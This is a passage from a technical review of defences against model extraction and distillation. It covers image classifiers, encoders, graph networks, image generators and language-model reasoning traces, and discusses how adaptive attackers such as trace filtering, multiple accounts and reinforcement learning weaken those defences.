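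The defence worked unusually well against ordinary Knockoff Nets copies. When the attacker queried a CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 pictures, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 85.2% to 61.8% and the victim's by one point. The best rival defence at the same loss of victim accuracy, the nasty teacher, left the copy at 76.7%. An attacker with ImageNet pictures from relevant categories still obtained a copy with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 91.8% without the defence.

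The threat model in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* covers only attackers who do not adapt to the defence. The supplement adds data-free attacks and a copy with a different architecture, but no attacker who tries to undo the matrix. The defence uses one fixed matrix for all queries, which is the kind of change D-DAE was built to reverse. If the matrix has an inverse, an attacker who learns the matrix can recover every original answer exactly.

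The attacker may not need the inverse. Noise transition matrices come from research on learning from wrongly labelled data, where, according to Wu and colleagues, they are usually used to correct for the errors. A model trained on noisy labels multiplies its output by the matrix before comparing it with the labels, so the underlying output can stay clean. A copier with a good estimate of $T$ could do the same by minimising $L(V(x)T,\,C(x)T)$. Neither document tests how well this would work against the learned matrices.

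### Testing against attackers who adapt

Earlier defenders had tested some adaptive attacks: learned reversal against the reverse sigmoid, training on labels against MAD and gradient redirection, and averaging against the ensemble of diverse models. But training on labels discards the probabilities, so it does not test whether an attacker could restore them, and a weak attempt at reversal can make a defence look safer than it is. The MAD results held for attackers who trained on labels or on the answers as received, but not for D-DAE.

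Watermarks had the same problem. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes that claimed to be robust, and for each one found an attack that removed the watermark and kept the copy accurate, though no single attack removed them all. Xu and colleagues write that earlier watermarks had faced only naive attackers, who know nothing of the defence. They distinguish these from adaptive attackers, who know the type of defence, and oracle attackers, who know everything about it.

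A defence that resists one adaptive attack may fail against another. D-DAE greatly weakened MAD, while smoothing barely affected it. Smoothing was more effective against DAWN, whose watermark appeared in 6.5% of checks after smoothing and 46.8% after D-DAE. A test therefore needs several attacks that exploit different weaknesses, including training on labels, averaging over repeated or altered queries, and learning to recover the original answers by running the defence. The 2024 tests of QUEEN included averaging, D-DAE and the partial Bayes attack. A new defence also needs a test against an attack designed for its own mechanism, such as the correction for a noise matrix.

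A defence should be judged by the best copy any of these attackers obtains, since a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Lukas and colleagues also let the defender choose the defence's settings, and they count the scheme as robust only if at least one setting defeats every attack. A defence that alters probabilities should also be compared with a service that returns only labels. Had the earlier papers made this comparison under the strongest attack, MAD would have looked worse than returning only labels on all four of Tang and colleagues' victim models.

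Even testing a defence against a broad set of attacks can only show that it withstands those attacks. *Model Privacy* (2025) tries to go further by deriving worst-case guarantees for defenders who don't know the attacker's strategy. ModelGuard-S has such a guarantee for the recovered probabilities, but Tang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test it against the full Bayes attack. Their partial table may have produced a weaker attack than the theory allows, despite its initial advantage.

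## 2022–2026: Defences for encoders, text, graphs and generators

Nearly all the defences so far protect image classifiers, and they rely on three features of these models. An image classifier outputs a short list of probabilities, so the defender can measure and limit changes to it. The list has a top class, which the defender can leave in place while changing the rest. The model also has a normal kind of input. Customers of an animal classifier, for example, send pictures of animals, so the defender has some idea of what a strange query looks like. Other kinds of model lack one or more of these features.

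### Encoders

An encoder turns an input into a representation, a long list of numbers, and gives similar inputs similar representations. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell representations by the query. A customer who wants to recognise birds can buy the representation of each photograph and train a small classifier on them, which takes far fewer labelled pictures than training a network from scratch. Developers often train encoders with self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data instead of from labels. For example, training may pull together the representations of two crops of the same photograph and push apart those of different photographs.

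Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied encoders by training a network to return the same representations as the victim. One of the losses they used, InfoNCE, compares pictures within a batch. In its standard form, the loss for picture $x_i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(C(x_i),V(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(C(x_i),V(x_j))/\tau\big)},$$

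where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is low when the copy's representation of a picture is closer to the victim's representation of that picture than to its representations of the others.

Their main victim model was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They judged a copy by training a one-layer classifier on its representations for each of several tasks. With a copy made using 250,000 queries, the classifier reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.3% using the victim's representations. The copy's accuracy was 57.0% on CIFAR-100 and 90.2% on pictures of clothing, compared with 71.5% and 91.9% for the victim.

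A representation reveals much more than a label does. The victim encoder returned 2,048 numbers for each picture, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten. In a separate experiment with a smaller encoder, a copy trained on representations reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a copy trained on labels from the same encoder with an added classifier reached 66.9%. On recognising house numbers, a task unrelated to the labels, the two copies reached 69.6% and 38.1% respectively.

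### Classifier defences on an encoder

Adding noise is the easiest defence to carry over, and Dziedzic and colleagues tested it. With random noise that had a mean of zero, customers and attackers fared about equally. At the highest noise level, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.1% for the customer's classifier and from 66.3% to 63.4% for the attacker's. Noise with a mean of 10 worked better, lowering the attacker's accuracy to about 57% and leaving the customer's between 62% and 68%. But the attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence. One who did could probably remove most of the shift by subtracting the average of all the answers received, because the noise adds much the same amount to each.

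They also tried replacing an answer with strong noise whenever it closely resembled an earlier one. This targets attackers who send two altered versions of each picture, and it reduced such an attacker's accuracy from 53.1% to between 41% and 45%. However, Dziedzic and colleagues had already found that attackers do well without altered versions. The detector also performed poorly, missing 35% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 12% of unrelated ones.

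Dziedzic and colleagues also argue against transferring two more advanced defences to encoders. Their objections are plausible, but they did not run either defence on an encoder. With MAD, an encoder has no top class to hold fixed, so the defender must find another way to make sure that the altered numbers still work for customers. This would require a stand-in for the customer's classifier as well as one for the attacker's copy, and the defender would have to guess each customer's task and labels. The puzzle defence, which Dziedzic had published with other colleagues a few months earlier, sets the difficulty of its puzzles from the votes of several teacher models. An encoder has no classes to vote on, and an ordinary query is hard to define when customers may bring any task.

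### B4B: noise that grows with coverage

A year later, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposed examining all of an account's queries together instead of checking whether each one is normal. A customer with one task sends pictures of one kind, and their representations occupy a small part of the representation space. Someone who wants to copy the whole encoder has to explore most of that space.

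To track this, B4B sorts representations into 4,096 buckets with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items in the same bucket. In the usual version of this hashing, the service draws 12 random directions and checks whether each representation points along or against each one. The 12 yes-or-no results identify one of $2^{12}$ buckets. The service records which buckets each account has filled.

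With $\kappa$ for the share of buckets filled, the service adds random noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda\Big(e^{\,\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,\kappa/\beta}-1\Big)$$

to every number it returns. The defender chooses a noise level $\alpha$ and the coverage $\beta$ at which an account should reach it, while a small $\lambda$ keeps the curve flat at the start. Dubiński and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$. An account that has filled 30% of the buckets then gets noise of 0.0002, which is negligible. At 60% it gets 0.03, at 80% it gets 1, and at 90% it gets 5.6. Their customers' tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000.

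The protected encoder was the same kind of public ImageNet model that Dziedzic and colleagues had copied. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on representations from the encoder or from a copy of it, first without B4B and then with it.

| User and queries | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, own pictures | 90.4% → 90.2% | 75.5% → 75.0% | 91.2% → 91.7% |
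| Attacker, 50,000 from ImageNet | 65.2% → 35.7% | 63.1% → 19.7% | 88.5% → 70.0% |
| Attacker, 100,000 from ImageNet | 68.1% → 12.0% | 61.5% → 20.0% | 89.0% → 69.6% |
| Attacker, 100,000 from the web | 64.9% → 41.0% | 59.0% → 34.4% | 84.5% → 72.9% |

With the defence in place, an attacker who sends more ImageNet pictures gets a worse copy on CIFAR-10, because the extra answers are the noisiest. Constant noise could not separate the two groups like this. A level of 0.1 affected neither of them, and a level of 10 lowered the customer's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 65.1% and the attacker's to 36.3%. (That last result is hard to square with another statement in the same paper, that customers' accuracy falls to chance at a noise level of about 0.5.)

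Coverage is a sensible measure if the attacker wants everything the encoder can do, but an attacker may want only some of it. Dziedzic and colleagues had also copied their ImageNet encoder using 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on that copy reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 65.2% when the copy was made with the same number of ImageNet pictures, although the CIFAR-10 copy was nearly useless for some other tasks. B4B would add almost no noise in response to these queries, because they would look exactly like a customer's. So B4B protects against copying the encoder's full range of abilities, but an attacker can still copy what is needed for one task.

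Some honest customers need to query broadly. A picture library making its whole collection searchable would fill the buckets much as an attacker does. The defender can make the defence more or less lenient by changing $\beta$. When Dubiński and colleagues set it to 30%, the CIFAR-10 customer's accuracy fell to 88.1%, even though CIFAR-10 was the narrowest collection in one of their comparisons.

### A different transformation for each account

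An attacker could keep each account's coverage low by opening several accounts. To counter this, B4B applies a different fixed transformation to each account's representations. It may shuffle the numbers in a representation, pad them with constants, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies them by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.

An encoder's output has no top class, which helps the defender. Customers train their own classifiers on the representations, so the order of the numbers doesn't matter to them, and the service can rearrange all 2,048 without doing any harm. Under a budget like MAD's, this would be a very large change. Affine transformations, padding and shuffling together lower customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Converting the representations into binary strings was harder for attackers to reverse, but it lowered customers' accuracy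 on house numbers from 75.5% to 68.4%.

An attacker can combine two accounts by sending some pictures through both and learning a map from one set of answers to the other. Dubiński and colleagues gave this attacker 10,000 shared pictures. With two accounts of 50,000 queries each, a CIFAR-10 classifier built on the copy reached 39.6% accuracy, slightly better than with a single account of 50,000 queries. With six accounts of about 16,700 queries each, accuracy fell to 26.6%.

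These tests fixed the total at 100,000 queries, so every picture the attacker sent twice meant one fewer new picture. An attacker who can send 200,000 queries faces less of a trade-off. In principle, a linear map can undo an affine transformation exactly, given 2,049 suitable shared pictures and no noise. The attackers in the tests did much worse than that, either because the noise spoiled the map or because they learned it badly. If they learned it badly, a more skilful attacker would recover more.

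### Graph models and flipped labels

A query to a graph neural network specifies one item, such as a paper in a citation network, and the answer may well be a short list of probabilities with a top class, as with image classifiers. But an attacker may need so few answers that the defences have little to act on.

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, limited the attacker to labels and to between 5 and 500 queries. The attacker does hold a graph from the same source as the victim's training data. The attack has three steps:

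1. The attacker obtains an encoder without querying the victim at all. For large graphs, an untrained network with random weights is often good enough, probably because every layer mixes an item's features with those of its neighbours. On one graph of Reddit posts, earlier researchers had found that a classifier on top of a random encoder reached 93.3%, against 94.0% with a trained one. For small graphs, the attacker trains the encoder by self-supervised learning.
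2. The attacker sorts the items into as many clusters as there are queries to spend, and asks the victim about the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. The attacker trains a small classifier on the encoder's output, using the labels that come back.

Podhajski and colleagues then made the service return a wrong label 10% of the time. The table shows the copies an attacker obtained with 100 queries.

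| Graph | Victim | Copy, true answers | Copy, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| Computer scientists | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Physicists | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photographic products | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia articles | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Flipping labels failed as a defence in these tests. It reduced the copies' accuracy by between half a point and about four points, far less than it reduced the accuracy customers received. With a tenth of its labels flipped, the service for the graph of physicists would be right about 86% of the time, making it less accurate than the copy, at 90.0%. Flipping did more damage when the attacker had only ten queries and could expect one false label among them. On a small graph of medical papers, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%.

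Defences that leave the top class unchanged have no effect on this attacker, who uses only labels. Detectors also have few queries to examine, since the attack makes only 100. PRADA had caught no attacks on image classifiers when it examined 50 queries at a time.

### ADAGE

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) adapts B4B's idea to graphs. It replaces the hash buckets with communities in the training graph, which are groups of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest. A standard algorithm finds the communities once, before the service opens. The service then assigns each query to the nearest community and tracks the share $\tau$ of communities that the account's queries have fallen into.

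If the service returns probabilities, it swaps the top class with a randomly chosen one with probability

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\eta(1-2\tau)}},\qquad \eta=10.$$

The defence swaps the label in about one of every 3,000 answers for an account whose queries have touched 10% of the communities. The swap rate rises to 1.8% for an account that has touched 30% of them, 50% at half, and 98% at 70%. Xu and colleagues swap labels because weaker noise would leave the top class unchanged, and an attacker can train on the top class alone. If the service returns representations, it adds noise using B4B's formula.

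The ADAGE paper tested its defence on six graphs against the three attacks that were then standard. On a network of 3,025 research papers in three classes, a copy of the undefended model reached 88.5% accuracy after about 226 queries. With ADAGE, the copy reached 36.9%, close to the result of guessing. Customers whose queries stayed within one community got between 87.3% and 88.7% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the unprotected model on the whole test set.

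The defence held up fairly well against adaptive attackers who used a single account. Repeating every query up to 200 times and averaging the answers made little difference. With 2,000 repetitions, a copy trained on representations came within about 14% of the undefended result, but this took an impractical number of queries. When an attacker knew the communities exactly and chose most of the queries from the same one, a copy trained on representations reached 55.2%, compared with 87.3% without the defence.

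An attacker with several accounts is a greater danger when the service returns labels rather than representations. For representations, Xu and colleagues use the same per-account transformations as B4B. A service can't transform labels this way, because a customer needs "cat" to mean cat. For labels, Xu and colleagues suggest puzzles and identity checks, which make accounts harder to open but don't stop an attacker from combining answers from different accounts. They report that ADAGE still discourages attackers who split their queries across accounts.

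The attack by Podhajski and colleagues would be a harder test of ADAGE, but they did not run that test. It should do badly from a single account, because it deliberately picks items from all over the graph. But it needs only 100 labels, so an attacker could divide the clusters among ten accounts, use each to query ten items from one region, and pool the answers without learning any map between them.

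ADAGE also assumes that honest customers query only a limited part of the graph. Xu and colleagues expect this to hold in most applications, and they found that accuracy remained high for customers who queried nodes in several communities. However, a bank that screens its entire payment network for fraud would query nodes in nearly all of them.

### Text classifiers

In theory, a text classifier is the easiest case. It returns a short list of probabilities with a top class, so a defender could apply MAD, gradient redirection or ModelGuard to its answers without changing the method. Attackers can copy such models. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that earlier researchers copied models built on BERT, a widely used language network, and that the copies performed only slightly worse than the originals.

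There is little evidence on the defences. The main tests of MAD, gradient redirection and ModelGuard used only image classifiers, so their strength on text is unknown. Lee and colleagues did test the reverse sigmoid on film reviews, among other datasets. The false answers that Shafran and colleagues tested worked less well on text than on pictures, because unrelated sentences can resemble the task's normal inputs. This is a problem with the third feature, the normal input. A photograph of a chair doesn't belong in an animal classifier, but almost any two sentences are a reasonable input for a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

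Defences that act on the query are also difficult to apply to text. MeCo adds small numbers to pixels, and SAME measures how far each pixel is from its reconstruction. Words, unlike pixel values, don't vary by small numerical amounts, so both defences would need redesigning, perhaps to work on the numbers that represent words inside the network. Researchers have measured transfer in the opposite direction with ADS-C, which applies a defence for language models to classifiers.

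### Image generators

Hu and Pang studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which were the leading image generators in 2021. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, the owner sells the generator's output.

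Image generators lack all three features. They output an image, so there are no probabilities to adjust and no top class to preserve. Their input is a latent code drawn from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and an attacker's codes are no more unusual than a customer's.

Even success needs a new definition, because there is no correct answer to compare with. Hu and Pang use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections of images through the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. With $\mu$ for the mean of those features and $\Sigma$ for their covariance,

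$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower value means the two collections of images are more similar. They define accuracy as the distance between the copy's images and the victim's, and fidelity as the distance between the copy's images and the victim's training data. "Fidelity" has a different meaning for classifiers.

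About 50,000 generated images were enough to make a copy that Hu and Pang consider acceptable. More images barely improved the copy's fidelity to the training data, because they bring it closer to the generator, which itself matches that data imperfectly. An attacker who copied a generator trained on more than 3 million images, then trained the copy further on pictures of classrooms, reached an FID of 16.47, better than the 20.34 from training from scratch.

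Hu and Pang propose limiting the number of queries, which works only as well as the service can recognise one attacker behind several accounts. Their other defences change what the service generates. Some move the latent code to a point between other codes, which makes the images more alike. If the service averages two independent codes, for instance, each number in the result has half the original variance, and the images cluster around the typical one. The rest add random or adversarial noise to the finished image, filter it or compress it. Hu and Pang found that these changes reduced the copy's fidelity for the same number of queries.

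Hu and Pang present this as a trade-off with usefulness, and the trade-off is worse than for classifiers. A classifier's customers may ignore the altered probabilities, but an image generator's customers are paying for the variety or sharpness that the defence reduces. Good public tools also exist for repairing noise and compression marks, so an attacker could clean the images before training on them, much as D-DAE restores altered probabilities.

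### How much rests on small pictures

These gaps exist partly because researchers have mostly worked on the same few tasks. Of the 47 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 38 used a victim trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. The next most common datasets were of handwritten digits (21 papers), clothing (18) and house numbers (15). Oliynyk and colleagues describe work outside image classification as scattered and too undeveloped to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. Their count covers attacks, but defenders usually test against published attacks and so end up using the same datasets. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey also covers defences, call defence research fragmented and say that practitioners have trouble choosing a method for their own case.

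CIFAR-10 is an unusual task for testing defences. It has only ten classes, which makes any defence that alters probabilities look weak, as in the ModelGuard tests. Pictures of a few familiar objects are also easy to find, and most networks learn to classify them quickly.

The newer defences have been tested on a similarly narrow range of data. Dubiński and colleagues protected encoders trained on larger photographs, but the customers in their main tests classified CIFAR-10, house numbers, clothing and one other ten-class dataset. The largest graph in the ADAGE tests had 34,493 nodes, far fewer than a social network or a bank would have. Both encoder papers name OpenAI and Cohere as examples of companies at risk. These companies sell representations of text, but neither paper tests a text encoder.

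## 2025–2026: Altering what language models write

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service draws one at random according to those probabilities. Customers usually see only the tokens drawn, so the defender has no list of probabilities to distort and no top class to hold fixed. But the defender can choose among different correct answers. A maths problem, for example, has many correct written solutions, and some may be less useful than others for training a copy.

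Reasoning traces are the text most useful to someone copying a model. Companies can withhold them, but researchers have also tried to make them poor training material while still letting customers read them.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, choose each token partly by how much harm it would do to a copy. They estimate the harm on a stand-in model with weights $w$, which gives token $x$ the probability $s_w(x)$. Let $\ell(w)$ be the stand-in's loss on a set of problems the defender cares about. Training the stand-in on $x$ for one small step of size $\eta$ moves its weights by $\eta\,\nabla\log s_w(x)$. The harm per unit of step size is then

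$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\ell\big(w+\eta\,\nabla\log s_w(x)\big)-\ell(w)}{\eta}\;\approx\;\big\langle \nabla\ell(w),\,\nabla\log s_w(x)\big\rangle .$$

A positive value means that learning this token would make the stand-in worse at the problems. Gradient redirection values the classes of an image classifier by the same kind of inner product. Computing it separately for tens of thousands of tokens would be far too slow, but the inner product can be read the other way round. It also measures how fast the log-probability of $x$ rises when the weights move in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(w)$, which is the direction that makes the stand-in worse fastest. So the defender stores a second version of the stand-in, moved a small step $\varepsilon$ that way, and compares the two:

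$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log s_{w+\varepsilon g}(x)-\log s_w(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

One pass through each version scores the whole vocabulary. The tokens that the worsened version favours are the harmful ones. The service then draws its next token with probability

$$\frac1Z\exp\Big(\tfrac1\tau\log V(x)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big),$$

where $V(x)$ is the victim's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

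Suppose the victim model has written "Half of 100 is" and only three next tokens are possible. The calculation below uses $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Token | Victim | Stand-in | Worsened stand-in | Score | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| "let" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "well" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.88 | 0.39 |

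"50" is still the most likely token, but "well" is now almost as likely. The service adds whichever token it draws to the text that the victim continues from, so small diversions can add up over a trace of several hundred tokens.

Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stand-in, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker's copy. They tested on school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. For comparison, they raised the temperature, which makes a model's text more erratic. In one test, raising the temperature made the copies worse than the original Llama model only when the victim's accuracy had fallen to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the victim's accuracy still at 70%.

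Few providers would accept 70% either. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a gentler setting with the same three models. On GSM8K, the victim's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% and the copy's from 57% to 34%. On MATH, the victim's accuracy fell by less than one point from 62%, and the copy's fell from 15% to 9%. Writing the answers took 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH.

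Accuracy doesn't capture everything honest customers lose, because a garbled trace can still end in the right answer. Savani and colleagues print examples from several defence strengths. When the victim model was still 82% accurate, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet was sound apart from a few slips, though it called her "Stingy Betty" at the end. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opened with the word "fiber" repeated and a refusal to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution. At 28%, most of the text was fragments of English and Chinese. Customers who read the reasoning to check it would be unhappy well before accuracy fell to an alarming level.

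### DOGe: retraining the final layer

Antidistillation sampling runs the stand-in for every token it serves. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, put the defence into the victim's weights instead, so that answers take no longer than before. They retrain only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. For the token at position $t$, the new layer in effect minimises

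$$-\log V(x_t)\;-\;\lambda\,m_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V\,\Vert\,S\big),$$

where $S$ is the stand-in's prediction for the same position. The first term keeps the text correct. The second pushes the victim's predictions away from those of a small model, much as the nasty teacher's training pushed its answers away from an ordinary victim's. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for the reasoning and 0 for the final answer, which leaves the answer alone.

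The training takes only 100 steps, and a provider can store both the ordinary and defensive layers and swap them as needed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after defensive training on GSM8K problems. The victim is the same 7-billion-parameter model as before, and the two copies have about a billion parameters each. ARC and CommonsenseQA test scientific and everyday knowledge.

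| Benchmark | Victim | Llama copy | Gemma copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The copies lost accuracy even on subjects that the defensive training didn't cover. These drops are measured from the small models' accuracy before they trained on the victim's outputs, so an attacker would have done better to skip that training. But the comparison doesn't isolate the defence's effect, because a very small model might also lose accuracy when it trains on the long traces of an ordinary reasoning model.

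The results are sensitive to $\lambda$. A third of the default value gave only modest protection, and about three times the default reduced the performance of both the victim and the copy to near zero. Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that copies of a DOGe model must perform badly. However, the theorem assumes most of what a provider would want proved, namely that text which is hard for the stand-ins to learn from is also hard for models the defender has never seen.

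DOGe typically adds expressions of doubt and redundant checks to otherwise coherent reasoning. In what Li and colleagues describe as a rare failure, the reasoning became a meaningless mixture of languages but still led to the right answer.

### Rewriting the trace afterwards

In a third approach, the victim model generates its trace normally, and another language model then rewrites it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewritten trace to keep the correct answer and read coherently, which rules out the gibberish that antidistillation sampling can produce.

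Their simplest version instructs the rewriting model to make the trace less useful for training. A stronger version searches for a better instruction. One language model generates several, and the defender rewrites a set of traces with each, trains stand-in models on the results and measures how much accuracy they lose. The defender then gives the scores to the first model, which generates new instructions. Ma and colleagues also tried a gradient method, which worked less well than plain instructions. It shifts the numerical representation of each token in a direction that makes the trace harder for a stand-in to learn, then picks the nearest real token.

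With the best instruction, copies scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a loss of up to 61% compared with copies trained on the original traces. More capable copies lost more. A 2025 rewriting method that removes the model's self-talk and puts each conclusion before its reasoning preserved meaning better but, according to Ma and colleagues, did little to stop distillation.

The victim's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting model was much larger, with 120 billion parameters to the victim's 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, and a company with a stronger model would presumably sell that one instead. Without a stronger rewriter, the gain would probably disappear, and the provider would still have to generate every trace twice.

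Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. One paraphrased the traces before training on them, and the other used a published training method that gives more weight to the informative steps. Both ended up with worse copies than an attacker who did not adapt. The paraphrasing test is weak because the tool dated from 2021 and tended to destroy the structure of the reasoning, so it provides little evidence about an attacker with a good language model. Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker draws on a single victim, which leaves out anyone who mixes the traces with data from elsewhere. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewriting defence separately and found that it can considerably lower the quality of the traces, even though they are required to stay coherent.

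### Copies that filter, ask again or keep training

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) reviewed the original tests of these defences and found that almost all of them used a simple attacker, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They propose that every evaluation should state how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions they have, and what the interface lets them control and see.

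They then retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, using only strengths that left the victim at least 70% accurate. Cleaning the collected traces before training, which requires no extra queries, was alone enough to recover much of the copy's lost accuracy. At all of these strengths, it also made the copy more accurate than it would have been without distillation. The claim that the traces are worse than useless therefore held only for an attacker who trained on them without cleaning them.

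Extra queries helped further. With twice as many queries as problems, the copies almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five strengths. The defence also forces honest customers to make extra queries. If it makes the victim wrong 30% of the time, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask about 1.4 times per problem on average, assuming all problems are equally hard. Libon and colleagues estimated that if attackers asked only as often as such a customer, their copies would recover almost completely at the higher strengths, where customers have to retry most.

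Allouah and colleagues gave their attacker no extra queries at all. They describe distillation as a game in which the provider chooses what to release, within a limit on how far it may depart from the original model, and the attacker chooses which of the released examples to emphasise. If $v(x)$ measures how much an output $x$ helps a copy, the provider's best reply to a fixed attacker is to serve outputs in proportion to

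$$V(x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x)} .$$

Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule, with $v$ estimated from the stand-in's gradients. The attacker's best response is to do the reverse and give the most helpful examples more weight in training. When the copy trained this way, its GSM8K accuracy under antidistillation sampling rose from 34% to 52%, compared with 57% without any defence. On MATH it rose from 9% to 13%. The defence therefore lowered the GSM8K accuracy of both the victim and the copy by about five points, whereas the passive test had suggested a 23-point drop for the copy.

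This contradicts Ma and colleagues' finding that extra weight on informative material backfires, but the two tests used different defences and different ways of choosing what to emphasise. Filtering out bad traces also helped in Allouah and colleagues' tests, though less than weighting did.

The same formula gave them a cheaper defence. If $v$ is the gap between the victim's log-probability and the stand-in's, the rule becomes

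$$V(x)^{1-\gamma}\,S(x)^{\gamma},$$

a blend of the two models, which they call a product of experts. It holds back whatever the victim finds much likelier than a weaker model does, and it needs no gradients. On GSM8K, with $\gamma=0.65$, the victim was 82% accurate and the weighted copy reached 49%, slightly lower than under antidistillation sampling. Answers took 1.6 times as long instead of 2.9. An AI judge also rated more of the traces as easy to check. It is a rather blunt way to protect a strong model, since the provider is selling text that has moved most of the way towards a weaker one.

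Attackers can also keep training a model after distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to problems with known solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers of reasoning models routinely do this, but none of the earlier tests included it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a small Qwen model from a victim protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the victim's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Right after distillation, the altered traces had clearly harmed the copies. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two weaker settings were almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces. They were also better than a model given reinforcement learning without distillation, so the attacker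 had still gained from the altered traces.

Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the victim having become a very bad teacher. They doubt that a provider could deploy even the weakest setting. The experiment covers one defence and a copy with half a billion parameters, so it doesn't show how DOGe or trace rewriting would fare. But both are designed to keep the final answers correct, and this kind of training relies on correct answers to checkable problems.

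### Back to image classifiers: ADS-C

In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) applied antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. They expected it to be stronger there because a classifier's customer receives the whole list of altered probabilities, so every change reaches the copy, whereas a language model's customer sees only one token drawn from them. Their attacker had the victim's training images without the labels, and the defence does not try to detect suspicious queries.

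The unmodified method reduced the victim's accuracy more than the copy's, which makes it worse than deploying a weaker model. On CIFAR-100 at strength $\lambda=0.5$, the victim lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy lost 5.9. On CIFAR-10, the victim lost 11.3 points and the copy lost 9.6.

Ullah and Khojasteh trace the failure to overconfidence. Well-trained classifiers give most pictures a top probability very close to 1. The median was 0.994 for their CIFAR-100 victim model and above 0.99999 for their CIFAR-10 one. The defence multiplies each class's probability by a factor, but when the other classes start with probabilities near 0, a moderate factor leaves them near 0. The same factor can change the top class for the minority of pictures that have a close runner-up.

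If the harm score of dog is 4 higher than that of cat and fox for each of two cat pictures, then at $\lambda=0.5$ dog gains a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ over each of the other two classes.

- The first picture has the true answer cat 0.999, fox 0.0006, dog 0.0004. Dog rises to 0.003, and neither the customer nor the copier notices.
- The second has cat 0.70, fox 0.20, dog 0.10. The served answer is cat 0.43, fox 0.12, dog 0.45, so the customer gets the wrong animal.

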